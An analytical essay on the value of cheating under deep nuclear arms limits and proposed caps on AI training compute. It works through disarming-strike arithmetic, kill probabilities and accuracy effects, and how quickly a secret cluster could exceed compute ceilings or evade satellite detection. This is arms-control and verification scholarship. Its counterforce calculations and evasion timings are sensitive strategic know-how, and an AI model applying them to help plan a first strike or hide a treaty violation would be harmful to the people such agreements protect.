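# Stability at low numbers and the value of cheating under deep arms and AI limits

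## Arms limits, computing caps and the basic claim

An arms limit is an agreed ceiling on how much of something dangerous each rival may hold. The United States and Russia have signed several for nuclear weapons, and a number of researchers now want similar ceilings on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Under any such agreement, one side might secretly keep more than it admits to. This secret stock seems to matter more when the ceiling is lower. For example, 50 hidden warheads are 1% of a limit of 5,000 but half of a limit of 100.

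If the limit is L and the hidden stock is h, the cheat holds L + h against the honest side's L, a ratio of 1 + h/L. A hidden stock of 50 gives a ratio of 1.01 at a limit of 5,000 and 1.5 at a limit of 100. A larger ratio does not necessarily give the cheat a larger advantage. A country with 150 warheads may be able to do no more to a rival with 100 than it could have done with 100 of its own, in which case it has risked getting caught for nothing. Or the extra 50 may be enough to let it destroy the rival's 100 on the ground. The dispute about deep limits, meaning limits far below what the parties could otherwise have, is about when the larger ratio becomes an advantage.

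### Nuclear weapons at low numbers

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with more damage than the attacker would accept. Minimum deterrence is the policy of keeping only enough nuclear weapons to inflict that damage after an enemy has struck first. *Revisiting ‘Minimal Nuclear Deterrence’* (Erästö, 2022) collects proposals of this kind for the United States, ranging from 311 to 1,000 warheads. A limit of 100 is lower than any of them. The American and Russian military stockpiles in 2021 were 3,800 and 4,495 warheads, so a limit of 5,000 is roughly the 2021 status quo.

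In theory two warheads would be enough, one that an attacker might destroy and one that it knows it cannot. Nobody plans on two, because of the risk of a disarming strike, a first attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Such an attack is easier against a few dozen or a few hundred weapons than against thousands. A hidden stock might therefore become useful at low numbers, since it would provide extra missiles for the strike. The usual protection is a survivable force, meaning weapons so well concealed, mobile or hardened that enough would survive a disarming strike to retaliate. Submarines are the standard example. Erästö thinks survivability depends mainly on how a country builds and deploys its weapons, and much less on how many it has. If that is right, h/L is a poor measure of danger.

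The threshold for "low" is a matter of convention. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, suggest benchmarks of 1,000 or 500 weapons each for the United States and Russia, compared with a world total of more than 64,000 in 1986. They start from a narrow definition by the analyst James Acton, under which stability fails when fear of an imminent enemy attack gives either side a real or perceived reason to fire its own nuclear weapons first. Because a perceived reason is enough, a government that suspects its rival has a hidden stock, and doubts that its own weapons would survive an attack, has a reason to shoot first whether or not the stock exists.

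Missile defences, like hidden weapons, matter more as the limit comes down, according to an argument by George Lewis that Reppy and Kelleher report. Defences that might stop a modest number of warheads hardly matter to a country with thousands. Once a country's arsenal falls below the number the defences might stop, it can't be sure of being able to retaliate, so it has a motive to build back up. Lewis expects the largest powers to face this problem below about 500 weapons, unless states cap the defences too.

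Two more distinctions recur in the literature on cheating. The first is between any breach of a limit and a significant violation, which is one large enough to change what the parties could do to each other. Fifty warheads over a limit of 5,000 would certainly be a breach but probably not a significant one, whereas fifty over a limit of 100 may well be significant. The second distinction is between covert cheating and open breakout. Covert cheating means breaking the limit in secret while claiming to comply, and the remedy is inspection. Open breakout means abandoning the limit publicly and racing. Inspection doesn't help against breakout because everyone already knows about it, so protection depends on how quickly the other parties can respond. A party can also combine the two, using a stock built up in secret as a head start in an open race.

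### Ceilings on AI training

In a training run, developers make an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it on many chips at once and adjusting its internal numbers as they go. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. To compare clusters of different chips, people convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training.

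A compute cap limits the FLOP used in a training run, or the hardware anyone may use without monitoring. A capability cap limits what a model may be able to do, however much computing power it used. Capability caps have received more attention lately. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common capability limits and keep them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet welcomes the idea but expects voluntary limits to give an advantage to developers who ignore them, and wants a global agreement instead.

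Detailed treaty proposals mostly set limits on compute, since inspectors can count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and finds four that specify thresholds. The lowest are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds ten times higher. The highest ceiling on a training run appears in both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Chapter 8* of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which sets out a plan for preventing artificial general intelligence.

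| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

The loosest ceiling is a thousand times higher than the strictest. In hardware, 10^19 FLOP/s is roughly 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and 10^20 is roughly 100,000. The strictest ceiling is very low. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what they would allow.

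Those who want ceilings this low fear that AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task could cause human extinction. Nobody knows how much training would produce such AI, so they want a wide safety margin. They also expect training methods to keep improving, so that a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year and a fixed ceiling becomes less effective at limiting capability.

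A warhead limit applies to a total, so hidden warheads add to the legal ones. A state that hides 50 warheads beside a legal 100 has 1.5 times the limit. A cap on training compute applies to each run separately, so the comparison is between the secret run and the largest run the rules permit. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues and ten times the ceiling in Al Ramiah and colleagues, but under a ceiling of 10^27, anyone with a licence could do a run of that size openly. A ratio of 100 is far larger than the nuclear ratio of 1.5, but a hundred times the computing power does not make a model a hundred times as capable.

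### The agreement with the lowest ceilings

The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States is the natural test case because its limits are the deepest. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow training below 10^22 without approval. It would also find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This is much stricter than requiring owners to register larger clusters.

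The plan also restricts research, because a cap on compute weakens as training methods improve. By the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP does roughly what a run of 9 × 10^24 did at the start, so the cap weakens even if nobody cheats. The coalition would therefore ban work on better training methods and check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, which makes the ban more feasible to enforce.

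The plan relies on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offending project if a state openly breaks out. It deliberately keeps existing chips so that people can go on using today's models, which means that a state that quits the agreement already owns the machines it needs. If the coalition had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving the others years to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning in exchange for an agreement that states might sign. They also acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building it themselves.

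One of their remarks, made for another purpose, counts against the ratio argument. Some people would track only newly made chips because these will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total. This seems right if the fear is that a secret project will create an uncontrollable machine. A cluster big enough to do that is dangerous whatever the legal limit, so h/L matters little. But if the fear is that the cheat will get ahead of its rivals, the limit matters a great deal, because it determines how far behind the honest parties are. Arguments about cheating under AI limits often mix these two fears, even though a deep cap can look good in light of one and bad in light of the other.

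All of this remains a proposal. No binding international limit on AI training exists as of early December 2026, and diplomacy has focused on other issues. At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. At Shenzhen on November 19, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).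 Campaigners want much more, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot.

### Three quantities

Whether a small hidden stock is worth having depends first on how much a cheat can hide. Lowering the limit L raises the ratio 1 + h/L if the hidden stock h stays the same, but h may also fall. To keep the hidden stock at 1% of the limit as the limit drops from 5,000 warheads to 100, inspectors would have to reduce what a cheat can hide from 50 warheads to 1. They may be unable to do that, but a deep limit could also come with much more intrusive inspection than a shallow one. For AI, the amount a cheat can hide depends largely on the size of the building, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find only facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

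The value of cheating also depends on what the cheater could do with the hidden amount at a given limit. For missiles, this depends on how many of the enemy's weapons each attacking missile can destroy, which the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner calculated around 1960. For AI, it depends on how much more capable the secret model would be than the best legal one, and on whether its owner could do anything decisive with the difference before the others caught up.

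The remaining quantity is the likelihood and timing of discovery. If inspectors find a hidden stock before its owner can use it, the owner gains nothing and faces a crisis. Timing is the greatest difficulty with a low compute cap, because a cheater can exceed it quickly. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed, a reasonable figure for large training runs, would need about three days to pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a month to pass 10^25, and nearly eight years to pass 10^27.

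## How many hidden missiles would upset a small balance

Suppose two countries agree to hold 100 missiles each, one of them hides 50 more, and each missile has an even chance of destroying the enemy missile it attacks. If the cheater fires only its legal 100, one at each target, 50 of the victim's missiles survive on average. If it also fires the hidden 50 as second shots at half the targets, an average of 37.5 survive. At a limit of 5,000, the same 50 extra shots would cut the average number of survivors from 2,500 to 2,487.5. The hidden missiles destroy an extra 12.5 in both cases. Whether that loss matters depends on how many surviving missiles the victim needs to deter an attack.

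In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) supposes that a country needs an average of 100 missiles left after an enemy's first strike to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 shots to destroy just over half of them. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs about 800 shots, because one shot at each missile leaves 200 and a second shot at each of those leaves 100. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs three shots at each, or about 2,400.

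Under an arms limit, the cheating side may legally hold as many missiles as its victim, so the number it would have to hide is the total it needs minus its legal missiles. The last row below extends the example by one more doubling.

| Missiles each side may hold | Missiles needed to leave 100 survivors | Missiles a cheat must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | about 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
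| 1,600 | 6,400 | 4,800 |

Each doubling of the limit adds one shot per target. To upset the balance at a limit of 400, the cheat must hide as many missiles as it declares. At 800 it must hide twice as many as it declares, and at 1,600 three times as many. A higher limit therefore makes a given hidden stock a smaller share of the total and raises the share needed to upset the balance.

Schelling concluded that, from this point of view, a higher limit on missiles is more stabilizing. This also applies to open breakout, which requires the same excess. He thought that a ratio of 2 or 3 to 1 might give one side dominance at small numbers, while at larger numbers it might take 10 to 1. With the figures in his example, the required ratio rises much more slowly and reaches 10 to 1 only when each side has 102,400 missiles. If the victim needed just one surviving missile, the ratio would reach 10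 to 1 at about 1,000 missiles. He also warned that this picture of a missile duel was far too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races.

Schelling (2005) made the more general point in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay of the same year. He reasoned that if an advantage is easier to get when both sides have few weapons, arms races might be more violent the lower the level they start from. His evidence was the calm American response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, which he attributed to a feeling that the United States already had so many weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance. He also imagined two sides that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles as they do. Both can stop at a modest level if they know each other's holdings, but otherwise each may feel obliged to keep building, even though neither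 is cheating.

### A formula for the exchange

We can generalize the example with four variables. N is the number of missiles each side may hold, which is also the number of targets. S is the number of survivors the victim needs. The kill probability, p, is the chance that an attacking missile destroys the one missile it is aimed at. A is the number of missiles the attacker must fire.

If the attacker spreads its missiles evenly, each target receives A/N of them. A target survives one shot with probability 1 − p, two shots with probability (1 − p)^2, and A/N shots with probability (1 − p)^(A/N). The average number of survivors is N(1 − p)^(A/N). Setting this equal to S and solving for A gives:

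A = N × log(N/S) / log(1/(1 − p))

A cheat must hide A − N missiles. For a limit of 400, log(4)/log(2) is 2, so A is 800 and the cheat must hide 400, as in the table.

This margin vanishes at N = S/(1 − p), when a single shot at each target is enough. With 100 survivors and an even chance of a kill, the limit is 200. Under any lower limit, each side could disarm the other with its legal missiles, so even perfect inspection would not make that limit safe.

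The same reasoning applies to 50 missiles hidden beside a legal 100. They upset the balance only if the victim needs between 38 and 50 survivors. If it needs more, the balance fails even without cheating, and if it needs fewer, the balance holds despite the cheating.

The formula assumes independent shots, an even spread over targets whose positions the attacker knows, and one warhead per missile. It also uses the average number of survivors, and the actual number varies. If an attacker fires 200 missiles at 200 targets, each with a 50% chance of a kill, between 86 and 114 targets will survive about 95% of the time. The formula also allows fractions of a missile per target, which real attackers can't fire, so it understates how many missiles they need. This error is small at a 50% chance of a kill but grows as missiles get better, so the later figures for better missiles count whole shots.

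The calculation also assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least can't see between salvos which targets it has already destroyed. An attacker that could see this would stop wasting shots on wrecked silos. It would need two shots per kill on average, or 600 missiles against a force of 400 and 1,400 against a force of 800. The hidden stock it needs would then fall from 400 to 200 in the first case and from 1,600 to 600 in the second. But this only works if the victim doesn't fire its remaining missiles between salvos.

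An attacker that fires all its missiles also has none left to make threats with. To keep 100 in reserve, it must hide 100 more than the table shows.

The assumption of one warhead per missile helps the defender most. From the late 1960s the United States, and later the Soviet Union, developed missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) points out that this gives the attacker a double advantage, because one missile can strike several enemy missiles, each of which may carry several warheads. Suppose a treaty counts missiles, each missile carries three warheads, and every warhead has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker with no hidden missiles can then send three warheads at every target, so the limit has to be 800 instead of 200 for 100 missiles to survive.

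The formula covers only missiles that the attacker can find. A missile on a submarine hidden at sea cannot be targeted, so it counts as a survivor from the start.

### The lowest limit that inspectors can support

Schelling's arithmetic seems to favour high limits. Jerome Wiesner, also writing in 1960, used similar reasoning to work out how low a limit could safely go. He argued that the smallest safe force depends on how many missiles a country could hide without serious risk of detection. Both sides need large forces to make hidden missiles harmless when inspection is poor, but they can manage with smaller forces as it improves. The parties could therefore start with modest inspection and a modest cut, then cut further as they gained confidence.

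Combining this rule with the formula gives actual limits. With 100 survivors and an even chance of a kill, as before, the limit is the N at which A − N equals the number of missiles a cheat could hide. If it could hide 50, the limit must be about 232, because an attacker needs about 282 missiles to reduce 232 to 100. If it could hide 500, the limit must be about 440. Counting whole missiles lowers these limits only slightly, to 225 and 433.

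The range of 50 to 500 comes from Wiesner's discussion of nuclear stockpiles. It was an estimate of how many large weapons might be missing from the accounts if inspectors used only physical methods to estimate a country's past production of nuclear material. He thought further study could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and hoped that questioning the people involved would reduce it too. He worried much less about new secret production, because he expected that a country could make or divert enough material for only a very few bombs a year.

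If a cheat could hide 500 missiles instead of 50, the limit would have to rise only from 232 to 440. The tolerable hidden stock is about a fifth of the legal force at a limit of 232 and larger than the legal force at 440. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants very low numbers, because a tenfold improvement in inspection lowers the limit only from 440 to 232. To go much lower, the parties have to need fewer survivors or make their missiles harder to destroy.

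The number of missiles that must survive to deter an attack is a political judgement. Some students of Soviet policy in 1960 believed that the leadership would sacrifice a third of the population and most of the cities for world domination. Wiesner thought that, on this view, one or two hundred American missiles had to survive. His own view was more moderate. He believed that Soviet leaders would not risk their major cities without a very serious threat, so they should be deterred if they believed that any missiles would survive. The next table applies the formula to three required numbers of survivors, still with an even chance of a kill.

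| Survivors needed | Lowest limit with no hidden missiles | With 50 hidden missiles | With 500 hidden missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 44 | 165 |
| 100 | 200 | 232 | 440 |
| 200 | 400 | 433 | 671 |

If a cheat could hide 50 missiles, a government that needs 200 surviving missiles must insist on a limit about ten times as high as a government that needs 10. Two governments could agree about the quality of inspection and still disagree about the limit, because they have different ideas of how many surviving missiles would deter the other side. Wiesner suggested starting with a deterrent force of 200 to 500 missiles, which fits the middle row quite well. He mentioned that separate US Army and Navy studies had found 200 relatively secure missiles adequate even without an agreement.

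Treating missing weapons as extra missiles simplifies the problem and mostly exaggerates the danger. To destroy a silo with a hidden warhead, a country also needs an accurate missile, a launch site and trained crews. Wiesner made a similar point when he proposed controlling warheads and missiles together, so that each set of controls would make up for gaps in the other. If a country could hide 500 warheads but only 50 missiles, its hidden striking force would usually be 50 missiles. The exception is when its legal missiles have room for more warheads than they officially carry. The country could then load hidden warheads onto those missiles, and inspectors who counted only missiles wouldn't detect the violation.

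Estimates of past production are still very uncertain. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials that the figure for enriched uranium could be off by 120 tonnes in either direction, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. In the extreme case, a single country would have hidden all of this and turned it into missiles. If each missile had an even chance of destroying its target, the limit would have to be about 1,645 for 100 of the other side's missiles to survive. This is well above the benchmarks of 1,000 and 500 that Reppy and Kelleher use for low numbers. The study examines a way to reduce this uncertainty by measuring the radiation damage in a plastic exposed to uranium inside enrichment equipment, which could help inspectors reconstruct how much a plant once produced.

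Inspectors would also have to count weapons that past treaties ignored. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), it covered only deployed strategic weapons, leaving out stored strategic warheads, tactical weapons and retired weapons. Earlier agreements mostly verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, not warheads. These omissions matter less at high limits, but at a limit of 232, a few hundred uncounted warheads in storage could make the agreement unsafe if their owner had missiles to carry them.

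### How much depends on accuracy

Wiesner gave an example to show how hard it would be to destroy a well-protected force. Each side has 200 missiles in underground concrete shelters that can withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. He calculated that to have a 90% chance of reducing this force to 10 missiles, an attacker would need 1,000 missiles accurate enough for half to land within a mile of their targets. A side that cheated would therefore have to hide 800 missiles on top of its 200, and Wiesner thought that even a fairly light inspection effort would detect a build-up of that size.

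We can check this with the formula. A thousand attacking missiles are enough to fire five at each of 200 targets. If each missile has about a 0.45 probability of destroying its target, an average of 10 targets survive. For a 0.9 chance that no more than 10 survive, the kill probability must be slightly higher, about 0.49.

The kill probability in turn depends on the lethal radius, which is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula. If R is the lethal radius and c the median miss distance:

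p = 1 − 0.5^((R/c)^2)

When the lethal radius equals the median miss, the kill probability p is one half, as in Schelling's example. Wiesner stated that a five-megaton bomb produces 300 pounds per square inch at about 0.7 mile. With a median miss of one mile, p is then only 0.29, and 1,000 attackers leave about 37 survivors instead of 10. A blast formula that Snyder uses gives a lethal radius of 0.77 mile, which raises p to 0.34 but still leaves 26 survivors.

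Wiesner did not give the yield of the attacking warheads, so he may have assumed larger bombs. A yield of about 12 megatons would reconcile the figures, as would a median miss of three quarters of a mile. The next table keeps his 200 targets and the 0.7-mile lethal radius, and varies only the accuracy.

| Median miss | Kill probability | Attackers needed to leave 10 of 200 | Missiles a cheat must hide |
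|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.29 | about 1,770 | about 1,570 |
| 3/4 mile | 0.45 | about 995 | about 795 |
| 1/2 mile | 0.74 | about 470 | about 270 |
| 1/4 mile | above 0.99 | about 190 | 0 |

Improving the median miss from a mile to a quarter of a mile removes the need to cheat altogether. The reason is that the exchange formula, with this expression for p put into it, becomes:

A = N × log2(N/S) × (c/R)^2

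The number of missiles an attacker needs rises with the square of the miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps the attacker as much as quadrupling the number of missiles, at least until the attacker needs only one missile per target. Yield matters less because lethal radius grows only with its cube root, so a bomb would need eight times the yield to have the same effect as halving the miss distance. Wiesner advised treating calculations like his with suspicion because they are so sensitive to accuracy, which is hard to find out, dangerous to rely on and liable to change as missiles develop.

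This weakens the idea that inspection sets the lowest safe limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but the safe number also depends on the missiles' accuracy, which inspectors can't see by looking at one. By the late 1970s, American intelligence knew the number of Soviet land-based missiles well but was much less sure how accurate they were. It credited the versions that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 with a median miss of 220 to 280 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found from Soviet archives that Soviet planners, working from flight tests, estimated the median miss at 350 to 400 metres.

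That may sound like a detail, but it makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Bunn and Tsipis estimate that a half-megaton warhead would destroy an American silo from about 300 metres away. The American figures for accuracy then imply kill probabilities of 0.55 to 0.72, and the Soviet figures 0.32 to 0.40. If a country needed 100 survivors, and each missile carried one warhead, the lowest safe limit without any cheating would be between 222 and 363 on the American estimates. On the Soviet ones it would be between 148 and 166. An American government could have rejected a limit of 200 as unsafe when its rival's missiles were too inaccurate to exploit it. Counting every Soviet missile correctly would not have revealed the mistake. (The real missiles carried between four and ten warheads, so the real limits would have had to be much higher. The size of the error is the point here.)

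The error affected policy even without a deep limit. In a 1978 American projection, by 1988 no more than about 17 of the country's 1,000 missile silos would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo. Fear of such an attack, the so-called window of vulnerability, helped justify a new generation of American missiles. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet ability to destroy silos barely reached the level that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

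### What a cautious attacker would need

Bunn and Tsipis looked at the same threat from the attacker's side. Analysts at the time credited the best Soviet missiles with a median miss of 250 metres. At that accuracy, one warhead has a 63% chance of destroying a silo, and two have an 86% chance if their errors are independent. This led to the claim that 2,000 warheads could destroy nearly 90% of the 1,000 American silos. But complex missiles sometimes fail. At a more plausible reliability of 75%, two warheads have only a 72% chance of destroying a silo, and about 280 silos survive instead of about 140.

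Reliability changes the number of missiles a cheat must hide by a similar factor. At a limit of 400, with 100 survivors needed and one warhead per missile, a cheat with missiles of this type would have to hide about 200 if all its missiles worked and about 480 if a quarter of them failed.

The assumption of independent shots is also doubtful, because some errors affect many missiles in the same way. If the attacker has misjudged the wind over a missile field, or the pull of gravity along the flight path, every warhead heading there may miss in the same direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over 2,000 warheads, but a shared error doesn't, so the attacker might do as well as the average in the formula, or very much worse. It can't find out which by testing, since no country can rehearse an attack on hundreds of silos. According to Bunn and Tsipis, an American missile typically went through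 25 to 30 test flights early in its deployment, followed by five to ten a year.

Warheads can also destroy each other. The first explosion over a silo gives off radiation that can disable another warhead within about 800 metres, then throws up dust and debris that later warheads must fly through. Two or three shots at each target may therefore achieve less than the formula predicts, and the five in Wiesner's example may fall even further short. This problem is worst at high limits, where the attacker needs the most shots per target, so it gives large forces an advantage beyond the one in Schelling's table.

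Given these uncertainties, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles. They also noticed that a cautious defender assumes the enemy's missiles work well, while a cautious attacker assumes its own may not. If both sides are cautious, it takes considerably fewer hidden missiles to frighten the honest side than to tempt the cheat to attack. In the example with a limit of 400, a hidden force of 250 would alarm a defender who assumed perfect reliability, but an attacker who expected a quarter of its missiles to fail would need to hide nearly twice as many. Fear might therefore cause an agreement to collapse even when the cheating is too small to give the cheat a usable advantage.

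### When nobody needs to cheat

Missiles have become much more accurate since 1983. Lieber and Press (2017) estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If an attacker sends two such warheads at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos survive with the 1985 odds and about two with today's.

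With a kill probability of 0.9 and 100 survivors needed, the safety margin falls to zero at a limit of 1,000 instead of 200. The higher figure is the top of the range of minimum-deterrence proposals that Erästö collected. To preserve 100 survivors, the limit would have to be about 1,045 if a cheat could hide 50 missiles and about 1,450 if it could hide 500. A country that kept all its missiles in silos under a limit of 500 would be vulnerable even to a rival that obeyed the treaty. Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear reductions could be destabilizing, partly because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets while its means of hitting them improve.

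These numbers need two qualifications. A kill probability based only on accuracy and yield leaves out missiles that fail to work. If one missile in four fails, p cannot exceed 0.75 however accurate the missiles are, and the margin vanishes at a limit of 400 or less. The requirement of 100 survivors is also open to question because it is demanding. If 10 are enough, the margin vanishes at a limit of 100 when p is 0.9.

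An attack could also use conventional weapons. Snyder calculates that an American Tomahawk cruise missile with a conventional warhead and a median miss of three metres has a 99.8% chance of destroying a missile in a Russian or Chinese silo. It burrows into the ground nearby and explodes, shaking the missile hard enough to wreck it. The JASSM, a smaller air-launched missile, has a 92% chance. These weapons have to get past air defences, and their range of at most 1,600 kilometres means an attacker would have to launch them from fairly close by. If they can reach the silos, they belong in A just as hidden nuclear missiles do, although a limit on nuclear weapons does not cover them and their owner has no reason to hide them. Russia has asked since 2011 for any future nuclear agreement to include them.

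## Why a small hidden arsenal might not matter

Supporters of deep limits can answer the ratio argument by pointing out that an attacker has to find and hit its targets, whatever weapons it uses. A country deters an attack with the weapons that would survive it, so a cheat's extra missiles are useless unless they would leave its rival with fewer surviving weapons than it needs to deter an attack.

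In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, criticized Americans for treating deterrence as a matter of matching Soviet bombers and rockets. His essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argues that deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. He expected deterrence to be much harder in the 1960s than most people believed, partly because they underestimated the Soviet ability to strike first.

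### Missiles that are hard to hit or to find

If each side is limited to 200 missiles and needs 100 of them to survive an attack, a kill probability of one half leaves no margin. The exchange formula gives very different results if the same 200 missiles are harder to destroy.

| Kill probability | Missiles needed to leave 100 of 200 | Missiles a cheat must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | about 270 | about 70 |
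| 0.3 | about 390 | about 190 |
| 0.2 | about 620 | about 420 |
| 0.1 | about 1,300 | about 1,100 |

At a kill probability of 0.2, the cheat must hide twice as many missiles as it declares, and at 0.1 more than five times as many. Fifty hidden missiles achieve almost nothing at 0.1. If the cheat fires only its 200 legal missiles, 180 of the victim's missiles survive, and firing the extra 50 as well reduces that to about 175.

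These figures probably understate how much concealment helps, because the formula treats every shot as independent. If the attacker doesn't know where a truck carrying a missile has gone, a second shot at the wrong place is as useless as the first. An attacker that can find only 20% of 200 mobile missiles leaves at least 160 of them. Firing more missiles wouldn't change that unless the attacker had enough to bombard the whole area where the trucks might be.

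Submarines give the best protection of this kind. Erästö quotes a 2018 American review that described the country's missile submarines as virtually undetectable, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Suppose 90 of the 200 missiles are at sea. The attacker must then reduce the other 110 to 10, which takes about 380 shots at even odds. A cheat would therefore have to hide about 180 missiles. If 100 are at sea, no number of hidden missiles would be enough.

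A small fleet may be vulnerable, though, because it can concentrate a country's warheads on a few submarines. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, counts 24 missiles on each American Trident submarine, with up to eight warheads apiece. One fully loaded boat could carry 192 warheads, nearly the whole of a 200-warhead limit. In *Minimum Deterrence*, a critical study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Payne (2013) warns that an enemy facing only a few submarines would put more effort into tracking them. A country could spread its warheads over more boats, at greater cost. But hidden missiles would do little to help an enemy find submarines. The enemy would need better sensors or intelligence, which a limit on missiles doesn't restrict.

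The protection is also uneven. Russia relies heavily on land-based missiles, many of them in silos, and Erästö notes that the United States seems to have the most advanced technology for detecting submarines. A hidden stock might therefore be dangerous if the United States held it, even if the same stock would be harmless in Russian hands.

### How few survivors are enough

The counterargument is much stronger if 100 surviving weapons are more than a country needs. Wiesner thought that any surviving missiles should deter Soviet leaders. Later, as President Kennedy's science adviser, he argued that the United States needed only a few hundred survivable nuclear weapons, according to Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985). They thought such a policy would allow the superpowers to cut their arsenals tenfold.

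In Forsyth's example, a country with 100 weapons loses half of them in a surprise attack but can still strike back 50 times. A single 300-kiloton weapon over central London on a working day would kill about 240,000 people at once, and Forsyth thinks few leaders, if any, would risk 50 such strikes. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought political leaders would recognize in advance that losing even one city to one hydrogen bomb would be "a catastrophic blunder".

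If 10 surviving missiles are enough, a cheat under a limit of 200 must hide about 660 missiles if each has an even chance of destroying its target, and about 2,500 if that chance is 0.2. Some of the advocates Erästö discusses go further and argue that retaliation needn't even be guaranteed, because an attacker who is unsure of destroying everything will hold back. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200 missiles, the cheat would need about 2,180 of its own at even odds, nearly 2,000 of them hidden. This assumes it knows where every target is, and the task is harder if it doesn't.

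The behaviour of nuclear states offers some support for this view. France, India, Pakistan and Britain each have fewer than 300 warheads by Erästö's count, and Israel and North Korea have fewer still. China was long the standard example of minimum deterrence. It had roughly 200 operational warheads in 2020 and apparently felt safe enough, although the American stockpile was nearly 20 times as large. However, China is now building up quickly, and the Atlantic Council interprets the build-up as partly an effort to make China's forces more survivable. The build-up is therefore evidence that a government can lose confidence in minimum deterrence.

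Payne's main objection is that nobody can know how many surviving weapons will deter a particular leader in a particular crisis. Enemy leaders may care less about their cities than about their own survival and their instruments of power, such as the army and the security services. Threatening those could take many more weapons, especially if the enemy has protected them. If a country needed 500 surviving weapons, a limit of 1,000 would leave no safety margin if each weapon had even odds of surviving an attack, even without cheating. Payne cites General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said 1,550 deployed warheads was the lowest number he could endorse.

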